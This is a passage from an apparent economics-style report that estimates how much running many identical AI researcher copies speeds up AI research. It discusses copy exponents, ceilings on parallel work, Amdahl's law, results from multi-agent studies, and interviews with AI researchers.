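In the running example, we have to reinterpret the 0.3 as the chance that two copies have the same idea. If all ideas are equally likely, there are only about three of them, and a million copies will find all three. If the ideas' probabilities instead follow a Zipf distribution with $s = 1.77$, two copies still have a 0.3 chance of matching, but a million copies would find about 3,500 ideas (own calculation). Comparing copies in pairs therefore can't show how many ideas a large number of copies would find.

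This limits what small tests of AI-generated ideas can show. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked frontier models for hypotheses that would extend published papers. On one set of papers, ten hypotheses from a single model counted as only 2.9 distinct ones, by a score based on text similarity. That is a severe loss, but it mostly reflects repetition of obvious ideas, and ten attempts can reveal little about rare ones.

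The trend as the collection grows is more useful. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that Moon and colleagues found that each additional AI-written essay added fewer new ideas to a collection than each additional human one, and that the gap widened as the collection grew. A higher $s$ for AI systems than for people would produce this pattern, but so would a fixed percentage discount if the gap is measured in absolute numbers. The finding therefore doesn't settle which formula is right.

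### From similarity to a copy exponent

The table shows the result of each formula as the number of copies grows, with similarity set at 0.3 (own calculation). The first two rows count independent researchers, and the last two count distinct ideas.

| Use of the copies | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies | Copy exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging judgments | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | None |
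| Searching for the best result | 5 | 126 | 16,000 | 0.7 |
| Finding equally likely ideas | 3 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Finding ideas with a Zipf distribution | 4.7 | 70 | 3,500 | 0.57 |

Two of the uses have no copy exponent because their gains level off. Fitting one anyway can greatly overstate the value of many copies. Going from one copy to ten raises the value of an average from 1 to 2.7 independent judgments, which would give a γ of 0.43. With that exponent, a million copies would be worth about 390 independent judgments, but the actual figure is 3.3 (own calculation).

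Real research combines all of these with work that a company can divide up in advance, such as writing separate parts of a program, where thinking alike does little harm. One simple way to get an overall exponent is to treat research output as a weighted product of the different kinds of work. Suppose divided work has a weight of 60% and an exponent of 1, search has a weight of 30% and an exponent of 0.7, and shared judgment has a weight of 10% and an exponent of 0. Then

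$$\gamma = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.81$$

and a million copies count as about 72,000 researchers (own calculation). The weights are invented, and the product form is generous. It lets more programming make up for poor judgment about what to program. If it can't, judgment could hold back everything else, and the power law would be too optimistic for large numbers of copies.

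So far the comparison has been with independent researchers. Since a λ taken from human research already includes some overlap, the γ that goes with it has to compare copies with people instead. For search, it is

$$\gamma = \frac{1-\rho_{\text{copies}}}{1-\rho_{\text{people}}}$$

If people's results correlate at 0.1 and copies' at 0.3, γ is 0.78, and a million copies are worth about 46,000 people instead of 16,000. For ideas with a Zipf distribution, the equivalent is $\gamma = s_{\text{people}}/s_{\text{copies}}$, so values of 1.25 for people and 1.5 for copies would give a γ of 0.83. The adjustment helps much less with averaging than with search. At the same correlations, a million copies whose results are averaged would be worth only four or five people (own calculation).

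### Mixed teams and shared notes

The formulas for averaging and search assume that every pair of copies is equally alike, but a company could train its copies differently or use several models. The averaging formula is easy to adapt, because with a large team only the mean correlation between pairs matters. If a company used three models in equal numbers, with a correlation of 0.3 within each model and 0.1 between models, the mean would be about 0.17 and the ceiling would rise from 3.3 to 6 (own calculation).

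How much a company would gain from mixing models is unclear. *When Agents Disagree* found substantially higher correlation within model families than between them. But in the hypothesis experiment, taking ten hypotheses from ten different models instead of one raised the number of distinct hypotheses only from 2.9 to 3.6. Bertalanič and Fortuna got mixed results from teams that combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. On one multiple-choice test, the ceiling rose from about 1.2 agents for a Qwen team to 1.9 for the combined team, which was also higher than the ceiling for a team of only Llama or only Ministral agents. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 1.2 to 1.8, but a team of only Llama agents also had a ceiling of 1.8, so replacing Qwen with Llama would have helped as much as mixing the models.

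The formulas also assume that the copies don't communicate. The effect of communication depends on what the copies are used for. When agents debated GSM-Hard problems, the correlation between their answers rose from 0.51 to 0.78, which is a reason to collect judgments before the copies see each other's answers. But a shared record of past attempts should help copies find distinct ideas.

Scherer's work suggests that running trials in sequence could provide some of this benefit at low cost. In the fighter example, the Air Force could build prototypes one at a time and stop at the first good design. With up to three attempts, this lowers the average cost to $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months. In a separate calculation, where each trial had a 1% chance of success and researchers learned nothing from failures, spreading the trials over two periods was much more profitable than running them all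 at once. A third or fourth period added little. Copies that could read the results of the first batch should gain more from a second one. Since they work quickly, the delay might be short, apart from the time that experiments take.

However, a shared record only removes ideas from consideration. If all the copies can come up with only the same 20 insights, then once the first batch has recorded them, the second will have nothing to add.

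## A ceiling on useful parallel work

Some of the formulas in the last section level off as copies are added. If copies average their judgments or draw on a small fixed pool of ideas, a million do no better than a thousand. In the idea production function, however, enough researchers can make a year's progress in any length of time, however short. Doing it in ten minutes would take about two million times as many researchers at a λ of 0.75, and about 630 billion times as many at a λ of 0.4 (own calculation).

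Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. He imagines a robot factory that wants to make each robot faster or more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team with today's tools, the factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes. The engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An exponent below 1 makes each extra engineer count for less, but it can't represent a point past which extra engineers add nothing.

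Trammell argues that no company could have enough chips to run every possible AI experiment at once and keep the best result. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would have $2^{10\text{ trillion}}$ possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit. Light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure that could store them all. This argument rules out only the crudest kind of brute force. It is a good reason to think that a ceiling exists, but it doesn't show whether 20 million AI researchers would come anywhere near it.

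### Whichever is scarcer

Trammell adds another input to the model, "parallelization technology", which is his term for the tools and methods that let researchers divide their work, coordinate it and recombine the results. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory's production line would let engineers test many changes at once. Another example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can productively use more computing power at once.

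Effective research input is then the smaller of two quantities. In the notation of the one-line equation (own simplification),

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}, \qquad E = \min(N, P)$$

where $N$ is the raw research input and $P$ is the most that current parallelization technology can put to use. Below the ceiling, this is the standard model. Above it, extra copies contribute nothing until someone improves the tools.

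Suppose automation gives a company with 2,000 researchers the labor of two million, but its tools can support the work of only 50,000. At a λ of 0.75, progress would become 11 times as fast instead of 178 times (own calculation). Buying more chips to run more copies wouldn't speed it up further.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a lack of research input limited progress more than the ceiling on parallel work did. If he is right, historical data contain information about λ and β but very little about $P$, because research rarely reached it. Chan and colleagues, citing Trammell's paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, acknowledge that the standard models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labor. They add that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited.

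Their own calculation of a tenfold acceleration still uses a constant exponent, λ. Reaching that acceleration takes about 8.5 doublings of software quality. If every doubling also doubled the workforce, 20 million researchers would become about 7 billion (this report's calculation). The forecast therefore depends on λ staying constant for a research workforce far larger than any that has existed.

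### Three ways the ceiling could rise

Better technology raises both the ceiling and the number of copies, $N$. After full automation, $N$ grows in proportion to software quality, $A$. Suppose the ceiling grows as $A^p$. Once $N$ exceeds the ceiling, the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{p\lambda-\beta}$, so progress accelerates only if $p$ is above $\beta/\lambda$, which is $1/r$.

Trammell distinguishes three cases, and each corresponds to a range of $p$ (own simplification, for an $r$ above 1):

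- The ceiling rises at least as fast as research input ($p \geq 1$). The conventional result survives.
- The ceiling rises faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research input ($p$ between $1/r$ and 1). An explosion still happens, but more slowly. The "frontier" here corresponds to the research input needed to keep growth constant, which rises as $A^{1/r}$.
- The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth ($p = 1/r$). Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

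If $p$ is below $1/r$, growth slows once the company reaches the ceiling. The table uses $r = 1.39$, the average from Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, with λ set to 1 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. It assumes the ceiling limits research from the start (own calculation).

| $p$ | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
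| 1 | 0.82 | 23 months |
| 0.85 | 0.91 | 48 months |
| 0.72 | 1 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | Never |

If algorithms have improved more slowly than research input has grown, there is no software explosion, with or without a ceiling. But if they have improved faster, historical growth rates alone are not enough to predict one when there is a ceiling. A forecaster also has to know $p$, which nobody has estimated.

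The starting height of the ceiling can matter as much as $p$. Suppose that at the moment of automation, the tools could support ten times as many researchers as the company has. If $p$ is 0.85, the workforce reaches the ceiling after about 25 months, when progress is 72 times as fast as at the start. If $p$ is 0.5, it reaches the ceiling after about 18 months, when progress is 3.6 times as fast, and progress slows from then on (own calculation).

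In the long run, $p$ resembles the copy exponent. A copy exponent of γ changes the condition for acceleration from $r > 1$ to $\gamma r > 1$, and a ceiling that limits research changes it to $pr > 1$. But with a copy exponent, a company can always speed up research by running more copies on more hardware, which it can't do at the ceiling. Estimating the two numbers also requires different evidence, because γ depends on how alike the copies are and $p$ depends on how quickly the tools improve.

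### Experiments that have to run in sequence

One reason for a ceiling is that experiments have sequential steps, which neither extra copies of an AI researcher nor extra computing power can shorten. According to Trammell, only technological advances, such as faster chips, can shorten them.

Programmers measure this limit by comparing a program's work, the total amount of computation, with its span, the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. *Parallelism*, a glossary entry from the parallel programming project OpenCilk, defines parallelism as the ratio of work to span, which is the largest speed-up possible with infinitely many processors. The same idea applies to a research program. If 2,000 people need a year to complete one, and its longest chain of dependent experiments takes six months, an unlimited number of copies could at best finish it in six months.

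The span depends on research methods, so it can change. Older recurrent language models processed a training text one word at a time, whereas transformers can process all the words of a passage at once during training, so using more chips can shorten the run. Reasoning models tend to lengthen the span because they generate long chains of intermediate steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

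Chan and colleagues mention two ways around long training runs. A company can keep improving one model after its main training instead of starting again, and it can make training more efficient, so that a model needs less training to reach a given level of ability. They say it's unclear how far either approach can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit progress.

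The problem is worse in some fields than in others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that abundant AI labor will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than high-energy physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. AI research seems to fall in between, since its experiments run entirely on computers but the largest take months.

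Similarity among copies has almost no effect on this part of the ceiling. A three-month training run takes three months whether or not the copies waiting for the result think alike. Similarity would lengthen the wait only if it led all the copies to overlook a quicker experiment that would have answered the same question.

### Coordinating copies that think alike

The other reason for a ceiling is the need to coordinate the researchers' thinking. For Trammell, a million AI researchers are useful only to the extent that they can avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results, spread out across promising directions and combine their findings. At any moment, a company can use only a finite number of researchers in this way. Trammell expects a one-time jump in that number from the switch to AI researchers, but raising it further is itself a research problem, and the same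 limits on parallel work apply to the copies working on it.

Identical weights make some of this coordination easier and the rest harder, because each copy can predict what the others would do. If a company gives a thousand copies a list of a thousand experiments, they can divide it without discussion, write code the others will understand, and expect the others to interpret results the same way. But if the company asks the copies to write the list, they will plan largely the same experiments, so a thousand lists may contain little more than one.

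The coordination ceiling is therefore the number of copies the company can organize or the number that have something new to do, whichever is smaller (this report's simplification). If the company's tools can organize 100,000 copies, but the copies can think of only 2,000 worthwhile projects and each project has room for ten, the ceiling is 20,000. Better tools for sharing code and results won't raise it, but copies with different training or a second model might.

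A ceiling discounts copies differently from the copy exponent, γ. With a ceiling of 20,000, a company with 5,000 copies loses nothing to similarity, while a company with two million gets no extra work from 99% of them. A γ of 0.8 would count the 5,000 as about 900 and the two million as about 110,000 (own calculation). If a forecaster uses both to represent redundant plans, the model discounts the copies twice for the same redundancy.

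### Exponents that fall as the workforce grows

A sharp ceiling is a simplification. A company would presumably first give extra copies the work that is easiest to divide, such as testing many settings of a training method. As the number of copies grew, it would have to divide work that is harder to divide, and each further increase would speed up research by less. The exponent would then fall gradually, without a single point at which extra copies become useless.

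Amdahl's law, a standard result about computer programs, has this form. If a share $\sigma$ of a program has to run in sequence, $n$ processors make it run

$$\frac{1}{\sigma + (1-\sigma)/n}$$

times as fast. As Kale (2019) points out in *Digital Transformation of Enterprise Architecture*, a program that is 99% parallelizable runs only 50 times as fast on 100 machines. It can never run more than 100 times as fast. Someone who tested this program on ten machines would measure a speed-up of 9.2 times, which looks like an exponent of 0.96. Extrapolated to a million machines, that exponent gives a speed-up of nearly 600,000 times (own calculation).

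The logarithmic formula in the footnote that credits Trammell also has a falling exponent, but it has no ceiling. The table compares it with three other formulas. All four have an exponent of 0.75 for the first small increase in the workforce (own calculation).

| Formula | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant exponent | 5.6 | 178 | 32,000 |
| Constant exponent, with a ceiling at 25 times the researchers | 5.6 | 11 | 11 |
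| Logarithm | 2.7 | 6.2 | 11 |
| Amdahl's law, with 25% of the work in sequence | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

These formulas differ by a factor of thousands for the workforces in takeoff models, but a study of a field that grows by a few percent couldn't distinguish them. The last row is probably too pessimistic for research as a whole, because Amdahl's law assumes a task of fixed size, and a larger workforce could take on more projects while it waited for the slow ones.

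In Tadepalli's model, research output can't exceed either the total amount of human and AI labor or the output that the human staff would allow if AI labor were unlimited. When AI systems can do half the tasks and supply five times as much labor as people, both limits are about six times the output of the human staff alone. Output is only 3.7 times as high, because the shortage of human labor takes effect gradually and causes losses well before the limit (own calculation). A model with a sharp limit, in which output equals the smaller of the two limits, would overstate output by about 60%. The limit set by human staff in Tadepalli's model disappears once AI systems can do every task, whereas Trammell's limit remains after full automation.

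### Whether an explosion remains likely

Trammell thinks automated research will still probably produce a technological explosion, and that bottlenecks on parallel work may not even delay it. He claims that the ceiling, which hardly anyone has studied, helps determine whether and when an explosion happens.

He also points out that automation speeds up research in ways other than adding researchers, since each AI system can become more intelligent or develop better research taste much faster than a person can. A company at its ceiling would therefore have good reason to use extra computing power to make its copies smarter or faster instead of running more of them. It could also assign idle copies to improve the coordination tools with almost no effect on its other research, although only a limited number could usefully work on that at once.

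One online commenter who broadly accepts the argument expects the coordination limit to go away eventually, though not soon. The commenter suggests that AI systems with lasting memory and continual learning might exchange their internal states directly instead of writing messages. Copies could then avoid redundant plans, and the sequential steps in experiments would be the main remaining constraint.

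Direct communication would help copies avoid repeating work that another copy has already started, but it's less clear that it would give them more ideas to work on. Copies that share their internal states might become even more alike, as happened on a smaller scale when debate made agents' answers to arithmetic problems more correlated. A company could then have too few different projects for a million copies, even if they were perfectly coordinated.

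The same commenter notes that the ceiling applies to technological progress, not to all economic growth. Robots that build more robots could make output grow explosively without new ideas. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion exclude this possibility because they hold the amount of hardware fixed.

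## What evidence can set the size of the discount

A company can put the same AI agent into teams of any size and give every team the same problem, an experiment nobody could run with a million human researchers. Trammell suggests doing this with NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. Programmers already compete in the NanoGPT speedrun to train it to a set standard in the shortest time. Increasingly large groups of agents would try to make the training more efficient over a fixed period. The results should show at what size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

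Turning such a result into an exponent takes one line. If ten times as many agents make progress three times as fast, the exponent is

$$\frac{\log 3}{\log 10} \approx 0.48$$

since $10^{0.48} \approx 3$. In general, it is the logarithm of the speed-up divided by the logarithm of the increase in agents.

### What a good test would control

Trammell warns that the test must separate the diminishing returns to parallel effort from the rising difficulty of the problem. A large team gets further than a small one, so it spends more of its time on the hard part, which makes its extra members look less useful than they are.

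The one-line equation implies that $n$ agents reach a given level of software in a time proportional to $1/n^{\lambda}$, whatever the value of β. Comparing how long each team takes to reach the same level is therefore a better way to estimate λ than comparing how far each team gets in the same time. Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 1, and one agent doubles training efficiency in a week. A hundred agents need a tenth of a week for that doubling, which gives the correct exponent of 0.5. In a full week they achieve about 3.5 doublings, which would give an exponent of 0.27 (own calculation).

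A test that could set the copy exponent, γ, would need four things:

- team sizes that span several powers of ten, with repeated runs at each size
- agents of the same speed and skill, with the same thinking budget each
- a fixed amount of experiment compute, or a separate series of runs in which it grows with the team
- a comparison arm in which the workers are just as fast and able but really differ, for example because they come from separately trained models.

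What the exponent measures depends on whether experiment compute grows with the number of agents. If every extra agent comes with its own chips, the exponent covers labor and compute together, like λ in Whitfill and Wu's model. With a fixed stock of chips, it covers labor alone and will usually be lower.

Comparing identical copies with a varied team isolates the effect of similarity. Each arm gives its own exponent, and γ is the exponent for the identical copies divided by the exponent for the varied team. If these are 0.40 and 0.50, γ is 0.8, provided that the varied team is about as varied as human researchers (own calculation).

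Trammell's other proposal, in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, is to check whether past improvements on the NanoGPT speedrun are separable, which requires no agents. If each one helps without the others, people could have discovered them all at once, but if many help only in combination with earlier ones, people could probably have found them only in sequence. For example, if 40 improvements of equal difficulty include a chain of ten that each depend on the one before, people working in parallel could have found all 40 at most four times as fast as one at a time (own calculation). This check would help to estimate the ceiling on parallel work, but not γ. It could also make research look more parallel than it was, since a change that works by itself in hindsight may have occurred to someone only because of an earlier success.

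### Teams of identical agents

At least one published test covers the range of team sizes that Trammell's proposal calls for. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch without Internet access. The agents had no manager, and their instructions were identical apart from an ID number. Each agent claimed a piece of the work, did it, tested it and merged it into the shared program.

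On pandoc, a document converter, 128 agents passed more than 30% of the tests at the 30-minute checkpoint. A team of 32 first did so at the 60-minute checkpoint, and a team of 8 at the 90-minute checkpoint. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which gives an exponent of 0.40. But if the checkpoints were 30 minutes apart, the 8 agents may have needed only a little over an hour, and the exponent could be as low as 0.25. It could also be well above 0.40 if the 128 agents reached 30% long before their first checkpoint (own calculation).

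The final scores from the same experiment give a much lower exponent. Averaged over five programs, the pass rate rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. If the pass rate is the measure of progress, the exponent is 0.08. On pandoc, going from 128 agents to 1,024 raised the final pass rate from 50.9% to 55.1%, an exponent of 0.04 (own calculation). A forecaster could take either 0.40 or 0.08 from this work. The 0.40 is closer to λ in takeoff models because it compares how long teams took to reach the same level.

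Benchmark scores can flatten for reasons unrelated to parallel work. In Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues' *AIRA2* (2026), eight agents worked on 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Their average percentile on the leaderboards was 81.5% after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours. Each further place near the top of a leaderboard is harder to gain, so the small rise doesn't show that two more days of research are nearly useless. A test that added agents instead of days would have the same problem.

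Rebuilding a program is also easier to divide than research, because the agents know what the finished product should do. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) tested agents on four tasks that require searching for better solutions. Four parallel agents beat one on three of the tasks, and raised the mean best score by 21% on a programming-contest problem called AHC014. On nanochat-autoresearch, where agents try to improve the training of a small chat model, four agents did no better than one. That task is the closest of the four to Trammell's NanoGPT test, and its result, taken at face value, gives an exponent of zero.

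I would be a mistake to read this as pure duplication, though.

The four agents slowed down as their sessions grew longer, and their best score on AHC014 improved by 1.2% over the second half of the budget. Letting agents communicate didn't prevent the slowdown. On another task, a team whose agents periodically forgot their earlier work finished with a score 15% higher than parallel agents that remembered theirs. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from agents getting stuck in their own line of thought, which would hold back a single agent too.

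A shortage of experiment compute can also make extra agents look useless. *AutoScientists* (2026), which also included a nanochat task, found that the best team size varied by task. It recommends using only as many agents as it takes to keep the available experiment compute busy. Some studies avoid the shortage by giving each agent its own equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had a robot to test its ideas on, and adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a successful way to train the robots. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave each agent a GPU, and eight agents ran about eight times as many experiments as one. But that amounts to eight times the progress only if the experiments test different things.

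Coordination tools matter a great deal in small teams. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) reports that adding agents often made results worse in earlier studies, because the agents made conflicting changes to the same files. Its own system resolves each conflict as it arises. As the team of software engineering agents grew, the total cost rose from $199 to $429, while the cost per percentage point of score stayed at $5 to $6. The exponent on spending was therefore close to 1, at least for small teams. The agents are all copies of one model, so this result is hard to reconcile with a large penalty for similarity in ordinary programming.

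The table converts the results that allow it into exponents (own calculation).

| Study | Agents | Measure of progress | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 8 to 128 | Time to pass 30% of pandoc tests | 0.40 |
| Zhan and colleagues | 1 to 128 | Mean final pass rate on five programs | 0.08 |
| *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* | 1 to 4 | Best score on AHC014 | 0.14 |
| *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* | 1 to 4 | Result on nanochat-autoresearch | 0 |

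*AI-Supervisor* (2026) had agents look for gaps in existing research, and the best gap scored about 4 whether there was one agent or seven. Taken at face value, this is another result showing no gain from adding agents. But the system kept only gaps that several agents agreed on, so larger teams had to pass a stricter filter.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports 260 experiments that gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps. This measures the effect of splitting a fixed budget among agents, which is easy to confuse with the effect of adding agents. On a web-research benchmark, agents working independently scored 35% lower than a single agent, while better-coordinated teams scored modestly higher than the single agent. When $n$ agents split a fixed budget, the equation multiplies progress by $n^{\lambda-1}$, so at a λ of 0.5 four agents would make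 half as much progress as one agent working four times as long (own calculation). The equation predicts a loss in this kind of comparison for any λ below 1, so a loss doesn't mean that extra agents add nothing.

None of these exponents is an estimate of γ, because none of the studies scaled up a varied team for comparison. If Zhan and colleagues' 0.40 applied to research, it would equal λ times γ. A forecaster who believes λ is 0.75 would then infer a γ of 0.53, a severe diversity discount, while one who believes λ is 0.4 would infer a γ of 1, or no discount (own calculation).

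### Agents with different starting directions

Two studies from Anthropic come closer to measuring the value of variety. In both, teams of Claude agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents different starting directions on the AI safety problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. They measured success as the share of the performance gap between the weak model and a properly supervised strong model that a new method recovered. The agents recovered 97% of the gap within five days, while two of the human researchers had recovered 23% after a week of tuning earlier methods.

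A second team of nine agents with no assigned directions improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families and found that the undirected agents soon concentrated on a few, such as self-training, while the directed agents kept exploring.

This is what one would expect if copies think alike and the resulting discount is large. To express the difference as a γ, suppose the directed team had reached a given score twice as fast (an invented figure). With a λ of 0.75, nine undirected copies would then have a γ of 0.58 relative to the directed ones (own calculation). However, there was only one team of each kind, and the list of directions may have helped because its suggestions were good, not only because they were varied.

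Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested the effect of variety separately from the effect of good suggestions. Teams of five agents tried to make a small model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Seven teams each got one human researcher's idea to share, seven got five different human ideas, one per agent, and seven got none. The average scores of the three groups stayed within each other's margins of error throughout, and the teams without any human idea finished highest.

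This seems to be because the variety didn't last. Chen and colleagues sorted the proposals into eight families and measured their diversity in bits of entropy, where 3 bits means the agents used all eight equally. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 equally used families, and teams with a shared idea started at 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 families. The difference was gone after about 20 proposals. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families (own conversions).

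The experiment shows that different starting ideas aren't enough to keep copies different, at least when they read each other's results. It is much weaker evidence about workers who would stay different, such as people or separately trained models. The convergence may also have been partly sensible. On jailbreaks and one other problem, the agents switched to a second training method once it performed better than the first, and a varied human team with the same results might have done the same.

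I give more weight to the seven-run comparison than to the single pair of teams.

 

When Chen and colleagues repeated other runs under identical conditions, the results varied by more than the gaps between the conditions they wanted to compare. A diversity discount is also hard to detect in noisy data from small teams. If λ is 0.75 and γ is 0.8, five fully varied workers would be only 27% faster than five copies, while a thousand would be 2.8 times as fast as a thousand copies (own calculation).

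Differences in role, as opposed to ideas, do seem to help. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared agents that shared their experience with agents that also had specialized research roles. In all seven comparisons, the specialized teams' programs ran with less delay, by 1.3% to 33.9%. But roles can help by dividing the work as well as by making agents think differently, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of similarity either. In Zhan and colleagues' largest teams, some agents specialized without being told to, for example by regularly integrating other agents' code. This suggests that copies can become different through experience alone.

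### Counting repeated ideas

Another source of evidence is how often AI systems propose the same thing. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 methods that their agents proposed for ten problems. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, 98% of the methods followed the same published approach. For power seeking, 95% used the same type of training. The agents seem to have followed whichever method dominated the existing literature.

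Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any research began. The ideas were heavily concentrated in a few directions, and further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced this concentration but did not eliminate it.

These percentages don't convert into a γ, because the number of ideas in a collection depends on how finely one sorts them. The methods for sycophancy amount to little more than one idea when sorted by general approach, yet the best score kept rising, because methods with the same approach differed in their data and details. Across the ten problems, Chen and colleagues found no link between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did.

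They also tried to make the agents more original by rejecting any proposal that wasn't surprising enough to another model. The best method's share of the possible improvement rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking. In a separate safety audit, the more original method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. With one run per problem, this is weak evidence that the agents' usual repetition makes their results worse.

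A human baseline is still missing. Human researchers also repeat each other when they crowd into fashionable methods, and λ already includes that repetition. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but they had at most seven ideas per problem, too few to show how quickly people would start to repeat each other. Setting γ from idea counts would require thousands of proposals on one problem from people and from copies, sorted by the same rule, to compare how fast the number of distinct ideas grows in each collection.

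### What five AI researchers expected

Expert judgment is the other obvious source of evidence. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine the company from the earlier calculation, with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would have their own chips. The table gives the researchers' estimates, with speed-ups calculated for this report.

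| Researcher | Years of normal progress, and time needed with the copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4 to 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3 to 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1 to 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time and computing power needed for experiments. One said that experiments were already waiting in a queue for chips, so more thinking wouldn't help enormously. They disagreed about how much a project could gain from better thinking with the same chips. Researcher 3 thought that better allocation of people and chips could speed up a project 10 to 100 times, while researcher 5 put the gain at 5%.

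These answers can't set λ or γ, because they mainly reflect the limits on experiments. If experiments kept up, the copies' speed alone should bring a speed-up of 30, and every estimate is below that. A speed-up of 20 from 900 times the labor gives an exponent of 0.44, and a speed-up of 2 gives 0.10, but both exponents include the effect of those limits (own calculation).

One researcher doubted that more researchers would mean proportionally more projects, because the work might be hard to divide and the copies might have to spend time reviewing each other's code. Another thought that copies with the same weights might coordinate better than people. Forethought does not report anyone naming the similarity of the copies' ideas as a drawback.

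The interviewees' silence about similarity is weak evidence, because the scenario hardly raises the issue. It has 30 copies of each employee, so a company with 1,000 different people would still have 1,000 different minds, far more variety than in a company that ran 30,000 copies of one model. The interview script also listed possible gains to ask about, such as fewer bugs and better-designed experiments, and similarity wasn't on the list. Forethought adds that the five interviewees came from its authors' professional networks and probably expect faster progress than most of the field.

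### From a few agents to millions

Even a clean measurement of 0.48 for ten agents would leave a forecaster with two problems.

Different causes of lost progress can produce the same exponent. Ten agents might make only three times the progress of one because they unknowingly run the same experiments, spend their time merging each other's code, or all overlook the same promising idea. An experimenter can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Chen and colleagues did this once, by removing the forum where agents read each other's results. The best method's share of the possible improvement fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, again in a single run.

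The other problem is that the data cover far fewer agents than the forecast does. Suppose measurements can only place the speed-up from ten agents between 2.5 and 3.5. The exponent is then between 0.40 and 0.54, and the speed-up from a million agents is anywhere from about 240 to 1,800 (own calculation). That range reflects only measurement error and assumes that the exponent stays constant.

The discount might shrink or grow as teams get larger. It might shrink because large teams can do things that small ones can't, such as the specialization that Zhan and colleagues saw at 128 agents and above. It might grow because a million agents could exhaust the good ideas for a problem almost at once, which ten agents rarely do. In one of Chen and colleagues' longer runs, twelve agents worked for a week on improving a larger model. They found their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of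 the 112 later submissions beat it.

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of research into hours, but their own teams had nine agents. The largest team in any of the results above had 1,024 agents, far fewer than the millions in takeoff models. That team was rebuilding a document converter, a task with a known answer that the agents could check as they went.

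## How much the discount changes forecast acceleration

A discount on parallel copies can affect a forecast in three ways. It can shrink the one-time jump in the pace of research when AI systems take over from people, determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down, and, if progress speeds up, affect how quickly it accelerates. Different formulas change different parts of the forecast, so saying only that copies "count for less" doesn't specify the discount's effects.

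In the earlier example, a company replaces 2,000 researchers with two million copies. The table compares three discounts for that company (own calculation), assuming that λ is 0.75 and $r$ is 1.39, the ratio of Ho and Whitfill's average λ to their average β.

| Discount on the copies | Pace just after automation, as a multiple of the old pace | Length of each further doubling, relative to the last |
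|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 0.87 |
| Each copy counts as a tenth of a person | 32 | 0.87 |
| Copy exponent γ of 0.8 | 20 | 0.96 |
| The company can use only 20,000 copies | 5.6 | 1.5 |

Counting each copy as a tenth of a person has the same effect as giving the company a tenth of the chips. Research starts more slowly, and every later doubling of software quality takes 5.6 times as long as it would without the discount. But each doubling still takes 13% less time than the one before, so the forecast is still an explosion.

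A copy exponent discounts the workforce more heavily as the number of copies grows. With a γ of 0.8, two million copies count as 5.5% of their number, and two billion count as 1.4% (own calculation). The exponent therefore lowers the initial jump and weakens the feedback that follows. A fixed ceiling on useful copies stops the feedback once the company reaches it. After that, better software adds no more research labor, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

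Like the earlier multiples for different values of λ, these jumps ignore the limits on experiments, so the last column matters more here.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

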